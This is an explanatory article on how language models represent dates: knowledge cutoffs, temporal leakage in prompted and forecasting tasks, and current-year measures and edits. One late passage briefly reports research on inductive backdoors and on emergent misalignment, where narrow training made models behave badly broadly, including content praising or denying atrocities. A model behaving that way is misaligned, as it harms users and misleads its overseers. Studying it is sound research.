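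Only the influence of fine-tuning data has been tested directly, and that test was about the current year rather than the cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, researchers fine-tuned copies of a small OLMo 2 model on the same examples but shifted all the years by a fixed amount. When asked what year it was, each copy gave an answer shifted by almost exactly that amount. A copy fine-tuned on examples without any years answered 2021, while one trained on the unaltered examples answered 2023. The two-year lag fits the accumulation argument, but the experiment didn't vary the amount of recent text in pre-training, so it can't show that this amount caused the lag.

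Fine-tuning can teach a model the right cutoff date as well as a wrong one. Developers can include the reported cutoff in the training examples or in the instructions that come before a conversation. That would explain why GPT-4o and the Llama models repeat their developers' dates to the month, even on subjects where their knowledge ends much earlier. Such a match shows that the model has learned a fact about itself, much as it learns who is mayor, but not that it can detect where its knowledge stops.

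## Can a model answer from an earlier state of knowledge?

Asking a model who was British prime minister in 2015 involves only valid time. The right answer is David Cameron, however long afterwards the model's sources were written. Asking what a well-informed person in 2015 would have expected of 2021 also limits what information the answer may draw on, which makes it the closest thing to an as-of query that a model can receive. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether EU citizens would be able to work freely in the United Kingdom in 2021. Seen from 2015, the sensible answer is yes, because Britain had not yet voted to leave the EU.

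The answer "no" is consistent with valid time, because free movement ended on 1 January 2021. But it relies on information about events after 2015, an error researchers call temporal leakage. A database avoids this error by ignoring every row entered after the chosen date. A model has no such rows, so people usually tell it in the prompt to ignore later events.

### Prompts that set an earlier cutoff

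Gao and colleagues told three models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that they had never learned anything later. They then asked three kinds of question:

- 675 factual questions ask directly about something that changed, such as who is president of the United States.
- 303 semantic questions ask what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
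- 689 counterfactual questions ask about a consequence of a later event without mentioning the event. With a cutoff in 2018, the Tokyo Olympics should take place in 2020, because nobody knew that a pandemic would delay them.

The average success rates were about 82.5%, 70.0% and 19.2%. In a direct question, the fact to withhold is the answer, and a model that associates it with a date can compare that date with the cutoff. The Olympics question contains no such cue, so the model has to work out that the games took place in 2021 because of something that happened in 2020, and then infer what people expected before that. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on these questions, which supports this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48% to 53%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o succeeded on 13% to 20%.

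But the 19.2% figure is probably too low. A model succeeds only if the cutoff changes its answer, so a model that already answers "2020" because it never learned of the delay fails. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that every model they tested answered correctly without a cutoff. With one of the same prompts, GPT-4o then succeeded on 57% of the counterfactual questions, compared with 14% in the original test. When they required the correct earlier answer, not just a different one, it succeeded on 51%.

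Asai and colleagues also found that success depends on how the model is asked to reason. Adding "Let's think step by step" halved GPT-4o's success under the stricter measure, to 25%, perhaps because free reasoning brings up later events. Asking it first to restate its cutoff in a sentence, and then to recall relevant facts with their years, raised success to 66%.

They next asked a version of Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The two added steps raised the average success rate from 72% to 90%. But the right answer under a cutoff was always "no", so a model that just denied more events would also have scored higher.

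### How much later knowledge leaks out

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on a more varied set of four tasks. Models had to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, give the dates of unpredictable events such as disasters, list facts about a Wikipedia topic, and name notable computer science papers. For share prices and events, the researchers first checked that a model could recall the later fact when given no cutoff date, because a model can only leak facts it has learned.

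The table gives the percentage of answers or claims that leaked. The first number in each cell is for a prompt that only places the model at an earlier date, the second is for one that also forbids later information, and the third is for a follow-up that asks the model to check its answer and redo it if necessary.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 87 → 7 → 5 | 87 → 44 → 26 | 36 → 6 → 7 |
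| Events, a week ahead | 67 → 38 → 34 | 60 → 27 → 3 | 97 → 98 → 20 |
| Events, a year ahead | 12 → 4 → 4 | 28 → 2 → 4 | 86 → 72 → 4 |
| Wikipedia facts | 13 → 10 → 13 | 20 → 21 → 23 | 14 → 14 → 15 |
| Papers | 82 → 86 → 81 | 66 → 81 → 40 | 78 → 77 → 39 |

No prompt worked for every task. Low leakage also doesn't mean that a model answered as somebody at the earlier date would have. Liu and colleagues counted a predicted share price as leaked only if it was within 3% of the real one, so a wildly inaccurate guess counted as not leaked. When they forbade GPT-4o to use later information, the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from $72 to $491.

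The questions about events have the opposite problem, because they describe the disaster as having already happened and then ask for its date. A model that answers may be accepting the question's premise and overlooking the time limit. Leakage was highest when the cutoff came just before the event. Liu and colleagues suggest that models confuse nearby dates because they rely on which facts occur together in text.

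Newer models still leak, as Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, using a modified version of the same benchmark. On the questions about events, GPT-5.4 leaked in 22% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42%. When the cutoff was only one day before the event, all three leaked in 44% to 50% of cases.

The prompt's wording and placement also affected leakage. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. A database query returns the same rows regardless of how the time limit is worded, so the model's sensitivity to wording suggests that the prompt shifts what the model tends to say but doesn't set a cutoff that the model checks each fact against.

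### Forecasts of events that have already happened

The main practical use for an earlier state of knowledge is testing how well a model forecasts. Finding out whether its predictions come true can take years, so researchers often ask about events whose outcomes they already know, a method called backtesting. If the model learned those outcomes in training, its score may reflect memory instead of skill.

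Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared nine models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had been resolved before all the models' reported cutoffs and the others after them. They graded each probability p with the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions and left the other 52%. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

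Reading the models' reasoning did little to reveal the leaks. When models wrote out their reasoning under the time limit, over 98% of the texts didn't mention later events, but the gap remained. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a historical rate of 10% to 20% and gave a probability of 4%. The lower number could reflect good judgement or a memory of the outcome, and the reasoning looks the same in both cases.

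A gap at the cutoff can also arise without leakage, because a model has more background knowledge about months close to its cutoff, which legitimately helps it forecast. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, although none could have learned the outcomes. Some of the gap that Li and colleagues measured may have the same cause, though they also found that the scores of two models with different cutoffs each worsened sharply at that model's cutoff.

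To measure leakage separately, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on text that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's reports stated the real outcomes. Both copies therefore gained the same background, but only one could leak the outcomes. A single report improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 compared with the other's, and 64 reports improved it by 0.063. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no reports.

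Even a faint memory can distort a score. Suppose an honest forecast is p and leaked knowledge moves it a fraction w of the way to the outcome y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(p − y), so the Brier score falls by

(p − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (p − y)² × w(2 − w).

If an event happened and a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gave it 40%, the squared error is 0.36. If leaked knowledge moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible gain. The gain is largest where the original forecast was worst, so leakage makes a model look most skilful on the events that were hardest to foresee. In the experiment, the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest questions because the model used less of what it had learned about them.

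On forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in only one released model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over earlier forecasts by related models dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff. The tests could have missed smaller effects in other models. On programming problems with known release dates, they also found significant drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at its own cutoff. How much leakage matters depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, a model without later knowledge predicted next-day share returns from news about as profitably as ordinary models.

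Leakage can also come from the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If a test made in 2024 contains only questions that already have an answer, the answer to this one must be "yes", because "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036. Even a model with no knowledge of later events could infer this.

### Models trained only on old text

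A more reliable way to keep later knowledge out of an answer is to leave it out of the training data. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* did this with a separate cutoff for each year, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applied the cutoff to fine-tuning as well, so that one assistant was trained only on text up to 1999. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

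In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several such models, including their own TypewriterLM, on historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. Descriptions of later events became less probable around the cutoff for the historical models, but not for a modern Llama model. They then asked the models about the events directly. The assistant version of Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and almost none after it. Under a looser standard that didn't require the year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. TypewriterLM also recalled almost nothing after 1913, but this is weaker evidence because it recalled so little from before then.

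Even these models know some facts from after their cutoffs. Talkie could name the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to faulty dates in the library records. The catalogue may date a journal's volumes by the year the series began, so later volumes passed a filter for text up to 1913. Fine-tuning can also add modern knowledge if a current model writes the example answers, so Luo and colleagues built their example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

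Leaving later text out of training makes a model less capable. TypewriterLM answered 43% of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model with about half as many weights. The loss is smaller with a recent cutoff, because there is more text to train on. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models with up to 4 billion weights that come close to ordinary ones such as Gemma 3 4B in language comprehension.

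A model that lacks later knowledge isn't automatically better at answering as someone from its period would. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. Historical models did best when the test compared the probabilities each model gave to real and unsuitable answers, but commercial models did better when they had to write their own answers.

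### Is there a usable record of what was knowable when?

Ordinary models can date many facts well enough to withhold them, but these experiments don't show that they keep a record of when each fact became known. A historical model lacks later knowledge in every answer, while a prompted model has to recognise each later fact and everything that follows from it. It often fails to do this on indirect questions and forecasts.

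A model may succeed at this using only valid time, meaning when a fact held. Elections and disasters become public almost as soon as they happen, so a model can withhold them by comparing the date of the event with the cutoff. This comparison can fail when an event becomes public much later. British codebreakers read German Enigma messages during the Second World War, but the public learned of it only in the 1970s. If asked for the public knowledge of 1960, a model relying on the date of the event would wrongly include the codebreaking.

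The Wikipedia task in *ExAnte* comes closer to testing this difference. It counts a claim as leaked if it is missing from an archived page but appears in the latest version, even if the claim concerns something much older. Leakage on this task stayed between 10% and 23% whatever the prompt. Models may be unable to tell when such facts became known, but some of the leaks could be well-known old facts that editors added late.

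Training can make a model use more of the information it already has. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on critiques that explained which claims in an answer were too late for its cutoff. Leakage on questions about events fell from 77% to under 1%, though a model can reduce leakage this way just by learning to refuse. On the Wikipedia task, where the model still had to produce facts, leakage fell from 22% to 14% and accuracy rose. Training on critiques that addressed only whether claims were true left leakage at 22%. The model evidently had some information about dates that ordinary prompts didn't make it use. However, the improvement could come from knowing when events happened rather than when people learned of them.

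## What year does a model take it to be?

To withhold later facts, a model has to compare each fact with some date. In everyday use that date is the present, and often nobody states it. A model can still name a year when asked. It also has to choose between "there were" and "there will be" when it writes about a year, and that choice implies a present even if nobody has mentioned one.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, researchers at Stanford University measured both of these years and then tried to change them. They found that the two roughly agree in a finished assistant, but that they come from different stages of training and changing one seldom changes the other.

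### Two measures of the present

The associative current year comes from grammar. The researchers give a model the words "In 1960 there" and record the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. They repeat this for every year in a range, such as 1950 to 2050. The associative current year is the first year y for which

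p(past | "In y there") < p(present or future | "In y there").

The present and future are in one group because English often uses the present tense for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| y | was | were | is | are | will | Past | Present or future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
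| 2022 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 2023 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 2024 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The past tense has the highest total probability for 2022 but not for 2023, so this model's associative year is 2023. "Was" is still the most likely single word for 2023, but the associative year depends only on the totals. The rows add up to 0.92 because other words receive the remaining probability. In the 13 pre-trained models the researchers tested, the five verbs received over 90% of the probability on average.

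The declarative current year is the one a model gives when asked. The researchers use ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants and "Today, the year is" for pre-trained models. They always take the model's most probable next token, then average the ten resulting years and round to a whole year. Some of the prompts for pre-trained models have little to do with the present. For example, "Write a story. Story: The year is" could reasonably be followed by any year.

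### The associative year follows the training text

For pre-trained models, the associative year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for perplexity dating. The associative year was too early for eight of the 13 models, right for four and too late for one. The researchers also tried adding a month, as in "In 2023 May there". The table shows some of the results.

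| Model | Training data ends | Associative year | With month added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | early 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |

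With months, the average error was 0.75 years, and more than half of that came from the larger OLMo 2 model. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average. But the 13 models share only five cutoff dates, so they are not 13 independent tests.

A rough calculation shows why the associative year should fall near the cutoff, and usually a little before it. Let D be the year in which somebody wrote a sentence that mentions the year y. Writers mostly use the past tense if D is later than y, and the present or future otherwise, so

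p(past | y) ≈ P(D > y | the sentence mentions y).

The associative year is then roughly the first year for which most of the sentences mentioning it date from that year or earlier. Suppose the training data ends in December 2023, and 55% of the sentences that mention 2022 date from 2022 or earlier, while 45% date from 2023. The past tense is then the less likely one for 2022, so the associative year is 2022, which is one year too early. On this account, the measure reflects the publication dates of the training text.

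Word counts from the training data support this. OLMo 2's pre-training has two stages, a long one on general web text and a shorter one on selected documents. In a sample of data from each stage, the researchers counted which verbs followed the exact words "In [year] there", and which verbs appeared in the same sentence as "in [year]". They then calculated the associative year from these counts, treating them as a model's probabilities.

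The exact phrase gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The looser count gave 2017 and 2023. The smaller OLMo 2 model moved from 2021 to 2023 between the stages, and the larger one from 2022 to 2024. Within each stage, the associative year stayed about the same.

The order of training seems to matter as well as the content. The models trained on much more text in the first stage, but after the second stage their associative years matched the second stage's text. The later text had largely replaced the earlier pattern.

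Other wordings, including sentences about a magic show and a choir, gave similar results. The researchers also moved the year to the end and compared whole sentences, such as "The party was fun in 2021" and "The party is fun in 2021". The probabilities of both versions rose towards the cutoff and dropped sharply at it. The drop locates the end of the training data, but it must be partly due to the model having been trained on few sentences about later years, in any tense.

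### The declarative year follows the fine-tuning examples

Before fine-tuning, the declarative year varies widely and is far too early. The smaller OLMo 2 model gave 2015 on average after the first stage of pre-training. After the second stage it gave 2011 on average, and its ten answers had a standard deviation of 15 years. The larger model gave 2016 after both stages. Each answer had a probability of only about 4% to 6%.

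After supervised fine-tuning, however, both models answered 2023 to every prompt that produced a year, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. The later stages of training made little difference. The training data ends in 2023, which is also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, so it is unclear from the released models which of the two matters.

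The copies fine-tuned on shifted years gave answers that shifted with the examples, even to 2223, although their pre-training data was the same. The years in the fine-tuning examples therefore determine the answer, at least when the examples contain years.

The result for the copy fine-tuned without years is harder to explain. The researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, leaving 76% of the examples. This copy answered 2021 every time, though with a probability of only 19%. Fine-tuning had evidently taught it to treat the question as having one answer, but 2021 itself must have come from somewhere else. That year is much closer to the cutoff than 2011, the model's answer before fine-tuning. Pre-training may have left a rough estimate of the present that the model couldn't express until it had learned to answer questions. Or the remaining examples may have contained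 other clues to their period, such as the names of recent products.

### Looking for the two years inside the model

To find out how the larger OLMo 2 model chooses a tense, the researchers searched for a single direction in its activations that controls the choice. They ran the model on pairs of prompts with different years, such as 1850 and 3000. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations at the last token of the year in the two runs, and let u be a direction of length 1. They replaced h₁ with

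h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁)·u] u,

which gives the first run the second run's value along u and leaves everything else unchanged. If u carries what the model uses to choose a tense, the tense in the first run should change to that of the second. They fitted u on 20,480 pairs and tested it on 1,024 others.

They found such a direction in the middle of the network, from layer 4 to layer 22. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, exactly the share in which both years required the same tense. The method found no such direction in a network with random weights.

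In the early layers, the direction responds to almost any number that looks like a year. When the researchers copied the activations for "1066" from the sum "50 * 2 + 1066 is" into a prompt about a year, the model's tense matched that number. This worked more than 90% of the time in five early layers but 35% of the time by layer 20. Copying from phrases without numbers, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed at every layer.

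The tense changed most when the researchers disabled the early layers at the year's tokens or the later layers at the end of the prompt. This pattern resembles the direct route from the year to the last token that Niwa and colleagues found for dated facts.

The direction carries information about the year in the prompt, but it does not represent the present that the model would compare that year with. A model might choose the tense by storing a value for "now" and checking whether the year in the prompt is earlier. It might equally have learned a separate association for each year, such as 1960 with "was" and 2040 with "will". The experiment changed the year in the prompt but not any stored "now", so its results are consistent with both explanations.

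The researchers found no consistent mechanism for the declarative year. They used four prompts, which asked for today's date or the current year, each phrased as a question or as a label for the model to complete. They put other questions or dates before each prompt to get the model to answer with a year, and switched off five layers at a time at one token. The tokens and layers that mattered were similar within each group of prompts but different between groups. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because attention heads tend to put spare weight on it.

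This is weaker evidence than the result for tense. The researchers searched for a direction that controls the associative year, but not for one that controls the declarative year. They measured only the first three digits of the year, so they would have missed a change from 2021 to 2024. The declarative year becomes stable only in fine-tuning, but they appear to have used the pre-trained model, so they would have missed any mechanism that fine-tuning creates.

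### Attempts to move both years

If both years depended on one stored value for the present, changing that value should move them together. The researchers tried four changes on versions of the smaller OLMo 2 model:

- They stated a year in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They first fine-tuned the model with "The current year is 2023" in that position, so that it would learn to use the information.
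- They fine-tuned the model on examples with shifted years.
- They edited the declarative year in the weights with ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact.
- They edited the associative year with MEMIT, which rewrites many associations at once.

Each cell below gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted examples | Declarative edit | Associative edit |
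|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
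| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The researchers tested the system prompt on all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year in 1.7%. (Another table in the paper gives 94.0% and 2.0%.) Without the special fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target, so it could match at most 12 of the 351. It matched about six, which is little evidence that the prompt had any effect on it.

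Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years moved the associative year only forward. When the researchers shifted the examples back by 6 to 35 years, it stayed at 2020. When they shifted them forward by 6, 18 or 35 years, it moved most or all of the way, though a shift of 200 years had no effect. This could be because pre-training includes a vast number of past-tense sentences about 2005 but few sentences of any kind about 2045. A modest number of new examples may therefore be enough to change the tense the model uses for 2045 but not for 2005.

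Even the forward shifts succeeded less than the years suggest. The researchers also scored the whole range from 1900 to 2250 against an ideal model that uses only the past tense before the target year and never from then on. With n years in the range, the score is

−(1/n) Σ log p(correct tense for y),

so lower is better. A model that gave both tenses equal probability for every year would score 0.69, or 1 if the logarithms are to base 2. The copies shifted to 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52. Their tenses crossed over near the right year, but across the whole range they did worse than a coin toss.

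Editing the associative year worked much better. That year came within six years of all eight targets, with scores of 0.10 or less, but the declarative year stayed at 2022 or 2023. After the edit for 1988, the model used the future tense for 1995 but still gave the year as 2023. The declarative edit had the opposite effect. The researchers don't report applying both edits to one model, which might give the right year on both measures.

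The associative edit was also large. The researchers trained it on 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, plus 20 earlier years and 25 later ones. It carried over to the years they left out and to a different sentence (they trained on phrases such as "In 1995 he" and tested with "there"). But they didn't try changing only a few years to see whether the others would change too. That would be a good test of whether the model stores a single "now".

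### Larger and newer models

Prompting fails less completely in other models. The table gives the percentage of the 351 target years that each measure matched exactly when the system prompt stated the year.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6 | 25.6 |
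| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100 | 53.3 |

The researchers conclude that prompting can't reliably shift the associative year, and it didn't reliably shift both years in any model in the table. But in the largest Qwen model, the associative year matched the prompt for more than half of the targets, and in two small models it matched more often than the declarative year did. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights did far worse than the one with 2 billion. Near misses count as failures, so the percentages may understate how much some of these models respond to the prompt.

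### A second belief, or a habit of prediction?

Slocum and colleagues offer a way to test claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that a model whose prompt says 1988 "really" believes it is 2022. They count an implanted fact as believed to the extent that the model applies it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

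The associative year does poorly on the first test, because it holds across many sentence patterns but doesn't seem to extend beyond them. The Stanford researchers wrote 29 prompts that named an event instead of a year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. If the model placed the event in time and compared it with a stored present, events after the cutoff should make the future tense more likely, but the past tense remained the more likely of the two throughout. However, English sentences that begin with "During" may favour the past tense anyway, and a model can hardly date an event it knows nothing about.

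The researchers then asked about the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as who last hosted the Winter Olympics or won the Nobel Peace Prize. They counted an answer as current if it was correct as of the cutoff. The pre-trained OLMo 2 models gave a current answer 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time, and they invented the rest. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave a current answer 25% of the time.

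The same pre-trained models thus imply three different present dates. Their grammar points to 2023 or 2024, they state a year between 2011 and 2016, and the facts they treat as latest are mostly older than the cutoff. Zhao and colleagues had found this last lag in Llama 2, whose answers fitted 2019 best, and they tried to make it visible to users. For each training question, they went back year by year from 2022 until the model's own sampled answers matched the right answer for that year. They then trained the model to begin its answer with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year" and that year, so that each fact has its own date instead of a shared one.

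The second test is whether the model keeps to a belief when challenged, which is different from failing to respond to a prompt. The associative year barely changes with the prompt in the small OLMo 2 model, but nobody has presented the model with a claim about the present and argued against it. A person who writes the old year on letters every January does so out of habit and still knows what year it is. The internal evidence doesn't settle whether the model holds such a belief, since the direction for tense represents the year in the prompt and nobody has located a stored representation of the present.

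A habit of text prediction is therefore the simpler explanation. It accounts for the match with the word counts, the move between the two stages of pre-training, and the failure to spread to events. But the small model falls short even as a text predictor. If a page is headed "1988", a good predictor should predict "will" after "In 2005 there", regardless of any belief about the actual date. The small model has learned which tense goes with which year, but not that the date of the page changes the answer. The largest Qwen model does seem to have learned this to some degree. But a model that followed the prompt perfectly might only be predicting text well, so success wouldn't prove that it had a belief about the present.

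If a developer puts today's date in the system prompt and checks that the model can repeat it, they have tested only the declarative year, which is the year the model says it is. The model may still write about last year in the future tense or give an answer that is three years out of date.

### Acting as if in another century

Fine-tuning can also change what year a model takes it to be, even when the training data doesn't mention a year. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it then acted as if it were in the 19th century in contexts unrelated to birds. The model must have connected the names with the period when people used them, and then drawn on other things it associated with that period.

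The Stanford experiment changed only the numbers in its fine-tuning examples, so an example about a smartphone released in 2023 would become one about a smartphone released in 2223. A model can learn from such examples which year to name without learning anything about life in that year. The bird names, by contrast, gave the model evidence of a period but no number to copy. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning on answers from 2010 also left dates out of the text. In both cases, a small sample from one period led the model to produce other material from the same period.

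A model can act as if it is in the 19th century without believing that it is. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this difference in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models speak as 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" transmits light, and 120 equally false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They then used a linear probe for truth, scaled so that the model's false statements average 0 and its true ones average 1.

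A prompt describing the character was enough to make Llama 3.3 adopt the identity in every graded answer. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character made it even more convincing when it talked about the world in general, but raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. When the researchers had the model state one of these false beliefs and then objected that many experts disagreed, it maintained the claim only 14% of the time.

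The role did have some effect, as the character's false beliefs scored higher than other false statements on the same topics. The researchers take this as a sign that the role selectively protects those beliefs. A more intensive method had a larger effect. It trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook, then on the model's descriptions of itself in that role. The score for the false beliefs rose by 0.12, and the model defended those beliefs 62% of the time.

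The largest change came from training that causes emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly in general. In Llama models trained this way, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the probe's scale. The bird-name experiment resembles this more than it resembles role-play, because narrow training again had a broad effect and nobody told the model which role to play. Training on bird names may therefore change what a model represents as true more than prompting it to play Darwin does. But Sturgeon and colleagues did not test a model trained on bird names, and harmful claims may behave differently from outdated ones.

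A model's ability to write in the style of a period is no better a guide to what year it takes it to be. An and colleagues made a model answer modern questions in Old English by adding a direction to its activations, but did not show that this changed what year the model took to be the present. In tests by Underwood and colleagues, Kimi K3, a modern commercial model, had a smaller date error in period writing (6.6 years) than the assistant version of Talkie, the pre-1931 model (12.6 years).

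Talkie learned almost entirely from pre-1930 text, so by the reasoning about publication dates, its associative year should be close to 1930. Yet it can't reliably place itself in time. In *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Landymore quotes David Duvenaud, one of Talkie's makers, as saying that it has no system prompt and that such models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their own cutoff. Training on old text alone evidently doesn't give a model a declarative year, just as training on web text alone didn't give OLMo 2 one.

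Nobody appears to have measured the associative year of the bird-name model, though it would take only a few hundred short prompts. If the model continues "In 1900 there" with "will", the change of era extends to its verb tense. If it continues with "was" while otherwise talking like a Victorian, its associative year doesn't match the era it talks as if it were in, as with the small OLMo 2 model when its prompt gives the year as 1988.

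## What do models do with dates later than their training data?

The year a model has learned to give as the current year stops changing when training ends, but people keep using the model. Every conversation with a released model takes place after its knowledge cutoff, so dates later than the cutoff are normal in its input. Several models have nevertheless treated such dates as errors, fiction or tricks.

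### Estimating the present from the cutoff

A model without a clock can still estimate the present date. Let c be its cutoff, r the time from the cutoff to the release, and u the time for which people use it. If they use it equally often throughout that time, the average present date is

c + r + u/2.

Suppose a model's training data ends at the start of January 2025, its developer releases it eight months later, and people use it for 16 months, from September 2025 to December 2026. The average date of use is the start of May 2026, 16 months after the cutoff. Four months of use fall in 2025 and 12 in 2026, so if somebody asks the model what year it is, "2026" is right 75% of the time, "2025" is right 25% of the time, and "2024", the last full year in its training data, is never right.

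Anthropic publishes enough dates to replace these assumed lags with real ones. In the table below, a model's period of use runs from the date in its version name, which is close to its release, until Anthropic withdraws it from its API, the interface that programmers use. The withdrawal dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The cutoffs come from Anthropic's help page, except Sonnet 4's, which Pęzik and colleagues list.

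| Model | Cutoff | Version date | Retirement | Midpoint of use | Gap from cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | February 2025 | 17 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | April 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | June 2026 | 9 months |

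For the three newer models, the gap is well below the 16 months in the example. The gap can be much longer for other developers' models. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists a cutoff of January 2025 and a release date of 19 May 2026 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its use began later than the average date in the example. The same list puts GPT-5.5's release less than five months after its cutoff.

The midpoint is only a rough guide to the average. Many people switch to a newer model as soon as one comes out, which makes the average earlier. But nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, so some people may use it for many years, which would make the average later.

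The model also needs an accurate estimate of its own cutoff, and most models' estimates are too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Adding 16 months gives January 2023, still about a year and a half before its reported cutoff. Training data contains little text about the months just before the cutoff, so a model that estimates its cutoff from how much it has learned about each year should move the estimate later before adding the time to release and half the period of use.

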